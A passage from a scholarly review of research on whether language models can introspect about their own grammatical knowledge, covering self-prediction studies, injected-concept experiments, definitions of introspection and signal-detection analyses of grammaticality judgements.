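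All the models in the twin study date from 2024. Lederman and Mahowald later described the study, which Mahowald co-wrote, as showing that some smaller models fail to introspect about their linguistic knowledge. That description is modest, since the study tested models as large as Llama-3.1 405B, but it suggests that the two researchers do not expect the result to hold for every later model.

The objection about the target would remain even with perfect twins and new models. Song and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence on its own as the model's real knowledge of grammar, and test whether the model has access to it when answering. But the answers might depend on the probabilities within the prompt, or on the separate encoding of grammaticality that Wang and colleagues argue for. In either case, a model could have good access to an internal state and still fail the test, because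 the test compares its answers with a different state.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Models trained to predict themselves provide the best evidence that a model can do this better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their response to a request would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out the response first. The researchers could check each answer by making the request in a separate conversation.

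Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on kinds of request they had not been trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

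| Model whose behaviour is to be predicted | Prediction by itself | Prediction by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so a general lack of ability cannot explain its failure to predict Llama. More examples did not help either, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000.

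Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On requests where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

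Song and colleagues object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama might predict itself better merely because it is more like itself than GPT-4o is. This objection led them to use twins, and it applies to the table, though less obviously to the experiment in which the behaviour changed. They also point out that the models needed fine-tuning. The two studies are compatible on this, because Binder and colleagues found almost no ability to self-predict before training, and Song and colleagues tested only models without such training.

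Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the mechanism. Given "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation, the model would internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the trained models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also be fully an own-distribution mechanism, because the report would depend on the same computation that produces the output. A question about grammar should be easier in that the sentence is already in the prompt and the network predicts its tokens anyway, but it is harder in that the answer depends on the whole sentence and not on a single most likely word.

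The ability was inconsistent even after training. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a simpler way for a model to predict itself correctly. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50. When later asked what its first or second word would be, the model often answered correctly, although its training had included no such questions. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to associate each prompt with its assigned word and reused that association when asked about itself, which does not require inspecting its own processing.

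### Descriptions of learned behaviour

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the training answer was always the gamble, for instance a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The training examples did not contain words like "risk". When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it chose "bold" in 54% of cases and otherwise mostly "aggressive" or "reckless". A version trained to avoid the gamble always chose "cautious".

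The model accurately reported something about itself that nobody had told it, which at first seems the opposite of the result for grammar. But this is weaker evidence of access than it looks, because the same fine-tuning also made the model describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking, though less strongly. That suggests the training had partly changed how the model treated risk in general. The spillover almost disappeared when Betley and colleagues added examples in which other people made ordinary choices.

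Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already link the behaviour to its description. People who take gambles tend to call themselves bold, so training a model on gambles could also make the word "bold" more likely. Consistent with this, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the hidden states, was enough to recover the full behavioural effect. If one added pattern changes both the choices and the description, the description can be accurate without depending on the choices.

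Similarly, an internal mark of ill-formedness could cause both a sentence's low probability and the answer "No". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for this kind of overlap by checking whether a model's decisions and its reports about them share computational structure. A common source would count in favour of introspection on that criterion, but the own-distribution account requires something more specific, a path from the probabilities to the answer.

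### Disowned words and injected thoughts

Other researchers change a model's internal state directly instead of comparing models. If the model's report changes accordingly, the state must have influenced the report. The main study of this kind is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025.

In the "bread" experiment described earlier, the model usually called the inserted word an accident, and tended to accept it as intended only when the researchers had also planted the matching internal pattern. To tell these cases apart, the model must compare the word with what its earlier hidden states made likely, or at least with some trace of an intention. Judging grammar from its own probabilities requires a similar comparison, but for a whole sentence that someone else wrote.

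In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its processing and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Base models' detection rate was no higher than their false alarm rate. Lindsey stresses that the model usually fails and that the mechanism may be shallow.

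Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Llama, which was among the models that showed no self-advantage on grammar, reported an injection in up to 32% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, and Qwen did so in up to 54%. Neither model's rate of correct identification exceeded 14%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is.

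Their controls are also a reason for caution. At one layer and strength where Qwen performed well, injections made it report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this under the same conditions, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller than the headline rates.

A signal that something is unusual, but not what it is, is a poor basis for describing one's thoughts, though it might be quite useful for a yes/no judgement about a sentence. These experiments didn't test that use, and an injected pattern is a much cruder disturbance than a wrong verb ending.

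### Cues that anyone could use

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these findings do not yet establish introspection. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it depend on internal states beyond what the input provides, and that the network produce it from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of its own states. Using hidden states is not enough, because a model does so in every task, including tasks that nobody considers introspective, such as classifying a film review as positive.

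Singh and colleagues tested the first condition on an experiment in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. The original researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model learned from examples in the prompt to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial encodings of the words, before any block of the network had processed them, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When they instead derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

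Grammar judgements are a weak test of introspection because the sentence itself contains all the evidence needed to make them. Anyone who knows English can predict that a competent model will assign a low probability to "Every child have studied". Comparison with a twin is a good control for this, since the twin receives the same sentence and lacks only the first model's internal states.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced the earlier finding on injected thoughts, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Singh and colleagues then added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models frequently reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.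 The reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

This matters less for the own-distribution account than for introspection, because the own-distribution account allows that improbability could affect the answer through a general sensitivity to irregular input. That sensitivity would still have to distinguish ungrammatical sentences from strange but grammatical ones.

### Privileged self-access

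Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Song and colleagues chose theirs with practical uses in mind in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Under their definition, a model's reports about itself must be more reliable than those of an outsider who uses no more computation than the model and has no special knowledge of the situation. The model's reports may still be unreliable in absolute terms.

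They give an example to show why a causal link is not enough. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. They argue that the "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* would count this as introspection, because it requires only an accurate report with a causal link to the state.

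Song and colleagues had four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). Each model then judged whether its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens from a model's probabilities, was high or low. The models nearly always answered high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging the temperature used for their own sentences than for those of other models.

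This test is hard to pass because the program applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network's only evidence of the setting is the resulting tokens. In the second experiment, no model was more accurate than chance, which also makes the lack of a self-advantage less informative, because the models may be unable to do the task with or without access.

The definitions give different verdicts on a model whose grammar answers really did depend on its own probabilities.

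| Definition | Would such a model count as introspecting? |
|---|---|
| *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* | Yes, if it accurately reports on those probabilities and they cause the report |
| Binder and colleagues | Only if a stronger model with the same training data could not give the same report |
| Song and colleagues | Only if an outsider could not do as well at the same computational cost |
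| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Only if the network also represents the fact that it finds the sentence improbable |
| Singh and colleagues | Only if the report requires information beyond the input and comes from a second-order representation |

An outsider with a twin of A can use the twin's probabilities as an excellent substitute for A's. If the two are almost identical, A can hardly be more reliable than this outsider, even if every one of A's answers depends on its own probabilities. The own-distribution account of grammaticality answers can therefore be entirely true without any privileged self-access. The twin study found no sign of such access, but this leaves more room for the own-distribution account than the study's title suggests.

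### Tests since 2025

Later work on newer models has mostly studied other kinds of self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports nine evaluations in which models described their own behaviour. The descriptions mostly fitted AI assistants in general, and phrasing the question in the first person made them more flattering but no more specific to the model. This pattern was not detectably different in the most capable models. Fine-tuning on records of a model's behaviour brought narrow gains but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to describe.

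*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals and leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access. It suggests testing for this by training a separate model to predict the first model's responses, much as Binder and colleagues did.

As of October 2026, Pasternak still treats the question as undecided for grammar, citing the study by Song and colleagues. His own experiments with newer models did not compare any of them with a twin.

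## How the form of the question changes the answer

The twin test puts the same question to different models, but researchers can also vary the question while keeping the model and the sentence the same. If a model's answers mainly follow the way people have answered similar requests, they should change when researchers reword the question, reorder the options or ask for a one-letter reply. The answers do change, sometimes by a lot. But changing the question can affect how many sentences a model accepts without affecting which ones it rates higher, and the best-known dispute about models' grammaticality judgements is partly about this difference.

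### Bias and discrimination

Suppose a model is asked whether sentences are grammatical, and it answers "Yes" for 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It is right about only 40% of the bad sentences, which is worse than tossing a coin, but it still discriminates between the two kinds because it answers "Yes" much more often for good sentences. A model that answered "Yes" for 90% of both would not discriminate between them.

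Psychologists separate these two properties with signal detection theory. In its simplest form, each sentence produces some amount of evidence that it is good, and the answer is "Yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one normal distribution for good sentences and another, with the same spread but a lower mean, for bad ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, measures discrimination:

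d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of good sentences that the model accepts, F is the share of bad sentences it accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not d′.

| Threshold | "Yes" to good sentences | "Yes" to bad sentences | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (the example) | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 |
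| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.03 |
| Strict | 60% | 22% | 69% | 1.03 |
| Lenient, no discrimination | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |

If the model in the first three rows compared a good sentence with a bad one and chose whichever had more evidence, it would be right about 77% of the time.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and an early version of ChatGPT on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The sentences came from eight areas of grammar, including nested clauses and comparatives like the Russia sentence. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, for 800 answers per model. Eighty native speakers answered the same question, ten for each area of grammar.

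The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "Yes" 74.7% of the time. Because exactly half the sentences were good, each model's accuracy and share of "Yes" answers determine how often it accepted good sentences and how often it accepted bad ones.

| Model | "Yes" to good sentences | "Yes" to bad sentences | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 69.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 0.47 |
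| text-davinci-003 | 94.7% | 83.5% | 55.6% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 82.0% | 68.0% | 57.0% | 0.45 |

People and models did about equally well on the grammatical sentences, but people did far better on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models are biased towards "Yes" and insensitive to the errors. They are right about the bias, but "insensitive" is too strong, because all three models accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones. A footnote in the paper gives a d′ of 0.63, which is low but above zero.

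OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by adding reinforcement learning to text-davinci-002. The share of "Yes" answers rose from 60% to 89%, while d′ changed little. This is only one pair of models, but the difference looks much more like a change in the threshold for answering "Yes" than a change in what the model could tell apart.

The bias toward "yes" is also slightly puzzling if models draw on earlier judgement requests, since "no" is probably the more common reply to such questions in training text. Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models may default to "Yes" when unsure, or that the bias may arise because training text contains much more grammatical than ungrammatical English. They call both explanations speculation.

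### Unstable answers

The models often contradicted themselves. Dentella and colleagues collected ten answers about each sentence. They counted an oscillation each time an answer differed from the previous one, and a deviation for each answer that went against the majority. Nine "Yes" answers followed by one "No" contain one oscillation and one deviation, while strictly alternating answers contain nine oscillations and five deviations. The models averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence. For text-davinci-002 on ungrammatical sentences, the estimate was between 2.8 and 3.8. Choosing each answer by coin toss would give about 3.8.

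This instability may show only that the evidence was close to the threshold, though they take it as a sign that the models had no strategy for judging the sentences. A program that samples tokens at random can produce unstable answers from a stable probability. If a model always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, consecutive answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and nearly three answers in ten will be deviations. The same model would answer "Yes" every time if the program always took the most probable token.

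Sampling does not explain the bias toward "Yes". When Dentella and colleagues kept only the majority answer for each sentence, the share of "Yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

People became more accurate and consistent as the sentences were repeated, but the models' answers did not stabilize. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because answering a question does not change a model's parameters. Earlier repetitions can affect a later answer only if they are still in the text the model receives.

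Changing the sampling temperature would not isolate the threshold either. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 factual discrimination trials with three models and found that temperature affected both sensitivity and the threshold. One reason is that temperature can change the answer as well as the model's confidence in it.

### The same sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the 80 sentences by turning each into a minimal pair and comparing the probabilities of the two strings. The two davinci models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs in every area except nested clauses, where people also did badly and got 47.1% of their judgements right.

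The difference in surprisal between a sentence and its partner also predicted how many people accepted the sentence, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. But half of the sentences were grammatical and half were not, and both the surprisal difference and people's acceptance separate those two groups, so the correlations would be sizeable even if surprisal could not predict which errors people tolerate.

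Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. The sentences labelled ungrammatical included one about a foreman who "presumably saved themselves", which is fine for speakers who use "themselves" as a singular pronoun. One group of people followed the labels on these sentences, and another accepted everything. In another area, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical.

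People had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had received an open-ended question. When Hu and colleagues told the models to respond with C or N, the bias towards acceptance disappeared in text-davinci-003 but remained in text-davinci-002. Both models still scored near chance, so the form of the reply had changed text-davinci-003's threshold for acceptance without making its answers much better. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people by the original labels.

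### Equal standards

In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that Hu and colleagues had scored people on single sentences but models on pairs. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) gives the fuller argument. The team found that the surprisal cut-off that best separated individual grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones was only 60% accurate for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. For the 13 models that Hu and Frank had tested, the best cut-offs were between 55% and 61% accurate.

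Several of their disagreements concern the data. Hu and colleagues counted the davinci reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C and excluded another reply that contained neither letter. Leivada and colleagues would count both as errors, and with that coding people are more accurate than either davinci model. They also point out that the sentences were online before anyone tested the newer models, so they may have been in those models' training data. The status of "themselves" is also a question about the data, and asking more speakers could settle it.

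The larger disagreement is about which measure to use. Hu and colleagues think a model's answers are a poor guide to what it has learned about grammar, and prefer string probabilities. Leivada and colleagues think a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, so it is a mistake to ask which of two is "more" grammatical. More data will not resolve this, because neither side disputes that the davinci models did well on pairs and badly on single sentences.

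The cut-off figures are also evidence about where the answers came from, although neither side used them this way. The best cut-offs would be right 60% and 58% of the time, and the models' own answers were right 59% and 56% of the time, as one would expect if the answers came from a rough cut-off on string probability. The models also accepted grammatical sentences with nested clauses only about half the time, despite their bias towards "Yes", which fits the same explanation because such sentences are long and improbable. But matching totals are weak evidence of a common source. A better test would check whether each model accepted its more probable sentences more often, among the grammatical sentences and the ungrammatical ones separately.

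### Larger models

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, repeated the experiment in September 2023 with GPT-4 (in ChatGPT) and Google's Bard, and reused their earlier ChatGPT results. They kept four of the harder areas of grammar, with 40 sentences and ten repetitions. GPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. GPT-4 did better than people on the grammatical sentences and worse on the ungrammatical ones. It also contradicted its previous answer slightly more often than people did, in 12.5% of cases against 9.6%.

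GPT-4 still leaned towards "Yes". It accepted 93.5% of the good sentences, and its overall accuracy implies that it also accepted about 33% of the bad ones, so it answered "Yes" about 63% of the time although only half the sentences were good. The paper reports that GPT-4 does not show the earlier bias because it performs above chance on ungrammatical sentences, but above-chance performance does not rule out a bias. With a d′ of nearly 2, though, the bias lowered GPT-4's accuracy much less.

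Dentella and colleagues attribute the improvement to size, although the models differ in other ways too. GPT-4's 80% accuracy is hard to explain by a fixed cut-off on string probability, which reached no more than 61% in any of the 13 models on the full set of sentences. If GPT-4's probabilities for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap in the same way, its answers must depend on something more accurate than such a cut-off.

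### "No" answers and first options

Not all language models are biased towards "Yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and the others asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, switching from the neutral form to a yes/no question increased answers equivalent to the second option ("No" for "Void") by 31% to 203%. No consistent pattern appeared in German or Polish.

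Braun's counts suggest that the models may have favoured whichever option came first, although he concludes that they lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. The neutral form of the question always named the same option first, and every rewording made the models choose it less often in all five English comparisons. For the disagreement question, "No" means the first option, so a consistent model would answer "No" as often as it chose that option in the neutral form. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times in the neutral form but answered "No" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "No" less often than they had chosen the first option.

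A preference for one answer option can lower accuracy without any loss of information. Suppose the evidence for the good sentence over the bad one averages 1 in log odds, with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the sentence the evidence favors would give 84% accuracy. With a constant preference of 1 for option A, accuracy rises to 98% when the good sentence is A and falls to 50% when it is B, for an average of 74%. Averaging the evidence over both orders removes the preference and restores the 84%.

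### Putting the sentence in a template

*How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of getting a judgement from a model. One of the most successful places the sentence after a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." and measures the probability of the whole text, without asking a question. The statement is the same for both sentences in a pair, so any difference must come from how it changes the model's predictions for the sentences.

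The table shows accuracy on BLiMP, as a percentage. The last three columns are averages over five wordings.

| Model | Sentence alone | Sentence in template | A/B question | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3 70B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
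| Qwen2 57B, base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2 57B, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

The template improved on the plain sentence in every model. In the framework of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, telling the model that the sentence is acceptable should make errors less likely, which widens the gap between the two sentences. Part of the gain may come from something other than the claim of acceptability, since Chen and Jumelet gained about two points in their languages by stating only which language the sentence was in. Testing a template that calls the sentence unacceptable would help to separate the two explanations, because it should narrow the gap if the model's probabilities depend on that claim.

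Ide and colleagues found that yes/no questions did best in five of the six models, whereas Hu and Levy had found them worse than forced choices. The scoring probably explains much of this reversal. A bias towards one answer lowered accuracy under Hu and Levy's scoring, but Ide and colleagues cancelled it by comparing the relative probability of "Yes" between the two sentences in each pair. Their A/B questions presented each pair in only one random order, and a preference for one letter accounts for part of the lower scores on those questions. Scoring can't fully explain the reversal, because Pasternak also cancelled the bias and still found yes/no questions the weakest method for judging emphasis.

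The advantage mostly disappeared in Chinese, where the template was the best method for all six models and yes/no questions beat the plain sentence only in the base version of Qwen2. Ide and colleagues also say that two models exceeded human accuracy on BLiMP, but they used the accuracy of individual human choices. The human majority vote was more accurate than any of their models.

The two best methods, the template and the yes/no question, failed in partly different ways. The template became less accurate when the good sentence had more tokens than the bad one, as expected of any measure based on string probability, but length barely affected the yes/no answers. The yes/no answers were better on subject–verb agreement for most models, while the template was better on ellipsis and quantifiers. So the yes/no answers did not simply reproduce the string probabilities, even when the text around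 the sentence was about grammar, though they could still depend on those probabilities after a correction for length.

Both methods had trouble with pairs in which the bad sentence reorders the words of the good one, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People scored 83.1% and 89.7%, a much smaller gap. The shared weakness is consistent with answers and probabilities having a common source, but the network may just represent word order poorly, which would harm both measures even if their sources were different.

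### "Grammatical", "acceptable" and "natural"

Some changes of wording change the right answer. "The yak near the turnips has outgrown its cardigan" is grammatical, but a speaker could reasonably deny that it sounds natural. A model that answers "Yes" when asked whether the sentence is grammatical and "No" when asked whether it sounds natural is then responding correctly to the difference in meaning. The meaning of "acceptable" lies somewhere between the two, and a model might interpret it as being about politeness or content. To test whether the form of a request affects the verdict, researchers need wordings with the same meaning, or sentences that should get the same verdict under every wording.

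Minimal pairs from BLiMP come close to meeting the second condition, because the good sentence should score higher on any of these criteria. Ide and colleagues found that the best-performing models' accuracy on yes/no questions varied little with the wording. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for base Qwen2 and 0.3 for instruction-tuned Llama-3, but 3.2 for base Llama-3, whose answers were the least accurate.

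Newer models are also fairly insensitive to how the task is framed. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 1,184 sentence pairs based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*. One prompt called the model a linguist and gave detailed instructions. A second called it a participant and gave short instructions, and a third split the short version between a system message and a user message. Each model judged every pair 50 times, and the prompt made little difference to average accuracy in each area of grammar.

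Most of the models chose the expected sentence more often than people did. Liu and Reiter interpret this as a tendency to over-accept sentences, but a model that must choose one of two sentences cannot accept both. Claude's scores were often close to 100%, which leaves little room for wording to matter. A better test would use harder pairs, such as those involving pronoun reference ("himself" and "themselves"), the weakest area across the models.

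### When form changes the ranking

A model can be equally accurate under two wordings but make its errors on different pairs. Ide and colleagues' majority votes help to check whether this happens. For the base version of Qwen2, a single yes/no wording was right on 89.0% of pairs on average, and a vote among all five was right on 89.5%. If the wordings had failed independently, the vote would have been right on about 99%. Instead, at least three of the five were wrong together on 10.5% of pairs.

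The answers therefore depended mostly on the sentences being judged rather than the wording of the question. This is evidence against the version of the earlier-requests account in which the model has learned only the form of the answer, but not against the version in which it has learned rules or labelled examples and applies them however the question is phrased. The five wordings were variations on one kind of instruction, so a less familiar request might have had a larger effect.

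Even if a change in the question's form made a model much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, that would not prove that the form determines its judgements. In Llama-3, yes/no accuracy was 73.6% in the base model and 88.9% after instruction tuning, although the accuracy of the plain sentence probabilities fell slightly. The base model evidently had information about grammar that its answers did not use. An awkward question can keep a model from using such information without giving it another basis for its answers. The earlier-requests account would have stronger support if the new form led the model to rank sentences differently, and the new ranking followed the verdicts in some particular kind of text, such as strict usage guides.

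*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how different these outcomes can be, although in a different task. In a pilot study, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI system. With each of five prompts, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings nevertheless separated the two kinds of message with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, which means that much of its problem was the threshold for labelling a message as AI. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, so they tended to rank the messages in the wrong order, which changing the threshold could not correct.

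A question can also state how common each answer is. If it says that 80% of the sentences are good rather than 50%, an ideal judge should add log 4, or about 1.39, to the log odds of "Yes" for every sentence, which leaves their ranking unchanged. When Laubrock stated such rates in the authorship task, base models adjusted too little and most post-trained models adjusted too much. The same manipulation would be a useful test for grammar, because it gives an exact prediction of how the log odds should shift if only the threshold changes.

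Labelled requests can change more than the threshold. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material, but on chat messages their order was reversed. The model had learned a way of judging that failed on another kind of text. If grammar exercises and usage guides have a similar effect, a model could accurately judge the kinds of sentence they cover but be systematically wrong about others.

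## Remembered verdicts, stated rules and written reasoning

According to the earlier-requests account, the labelled examples and rules in a model's training text determine which sentences it accepts. There may be a great deal of this material. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one collection of more than 70,000 questions about English that learners posted on just two online forums. A model could use this material in several ways, and each would fail on different sentences.

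### Verdicts, analogies and rules

A model might have memorised the verdict on a particular sentence, such as that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical. This would not help with other sentences, and it could produce errors on close copies. "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" contains an agreement error, but a model that matched it to the famous sentence and repeated the verdict would accept it.

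A model could also judge a new sentence by its resemblance to labelled ones, or apply a rule it has read. These two methods usually give the same answer, but not always. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, discuss a pair from BLiMP that separates them:

- "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes." (grammatical)
- "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes." (ungrammatical)

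The word "ever" needs something like a negation or "only" that applies to the part of the sentence it is in. In the second sentence, "only" applies just to Danielle. Since "only" comes before "ever" in both sentences, both resemble correct textbook examples, and a model that went by resemblance would probably accept both. A model that applied the rule would reject the second, if it could work out what "only" applies to.

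| Basis of the answer | Famous example | New sentence of a known type | Construction nobody has discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered verdict | The published verdict, perhaps even after a change that makes it wrong | Habitual answer | Habitual answer |
| Analogy with labelled sentences | The published verdict | Correct unless the resemblance is misleading | Depends on which labelled sentence happens to look closest |
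| Remembered rule | Correct if the rule covers it | Correct even where the resemblance is misleading | Habitual answer, unless a more general rule applies |

### Published test sentences

A test is contaminated if its items were in the model's training text. This is a serious possibility for grammaticality judgements, because researchers publish the sentences with the right answers. BLiMP has been public since 2019, and Leivada and colleagues have raised the problem for the 80 sentences in their dispute with Hu and colleagues.

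Liu and Reiter's sentence pairs come from journal articles of 2001 to 2010, and earlier researchers published them as a labelled set in 2013. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often close to 100% correct on them. Liu and Reiter worry that models may have been trained on too little text of this specialised kind. It seems at least as reasonable to worry that models may have been trained on these sentences and their verdicts, which Liu and Reiter do not test for. Their materials would allow a partial test, because for each construction the earlier researchers took one pair from an article and wrote seven variants of it. A model that remembered verdicts from the journal should do better on the original pair than on the variants. Since all eight pairs have been public for years, newly written variants would make a better comparison.

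The models' mistakes are more informative than their successes here. One of the pairs on which Liu and Reiter's models did worst was "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" and the same sentence with "herself". "Himself" is correct because Jack would be doing the caring, but "Sally" is the name nearer to the pronoun. The label for this pair is as public as the others, but the models still made the error.

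BLiMP offers similar evidence. From its 67 sets of sentence pairs, Scheinberg and colleagues chose 20 on which GPT-4o had done relatively badly. GPT-4o picked the right sentence in 78.0% of those pairs, so it evidently could not recall all the published labels. It scored nearly perfectly on many of the other sets, where it may have remembered the labels or just found the sentences easy.

Models can also have trouble with constructions that linguists know well. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models were sensitive to some classic constraints but less consistent on across-the-board extraction, the construction in Katzir's example "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about". Linguists have published many labelled examples of this construction, so it is not obvious why models would do worse on it if they mainly repeated published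 verdicts.

None of this rules out contamination in any particular test. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so researchers could generate new sentences from the same templates and compare a model's accuracy on the old and new ones. Lower accuracy on the new sentences would indicate remembered verdicts. Equal accuracy would be harder to interpret, because each new sentence would closely resemble a thousand labelled ones, and the model could still judge it by analogy with them.

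### Altered word orders

Changing the grammar itself makes remembered verdicts useless or misleading. In an early experiment of this kind, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?*) rearranged the subject, verb and object of 100 English sentences into each of the five other possible orders. They told the model which order the altered English used and asked it to identify the main subject and main verb, but did not ask for grammaticality judgements.

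GPT-4 answered correctly for 88% of the ordinary sentences but only 63% to 68% of the rearranged ones. It could follow the instructions, since it turned short sentences such as "anna john saw" back into normal English at least 92% of the time. An early Claude model did no worse on the rearranged sentences, but it answered correctly for only 55% of the ordinary ones.

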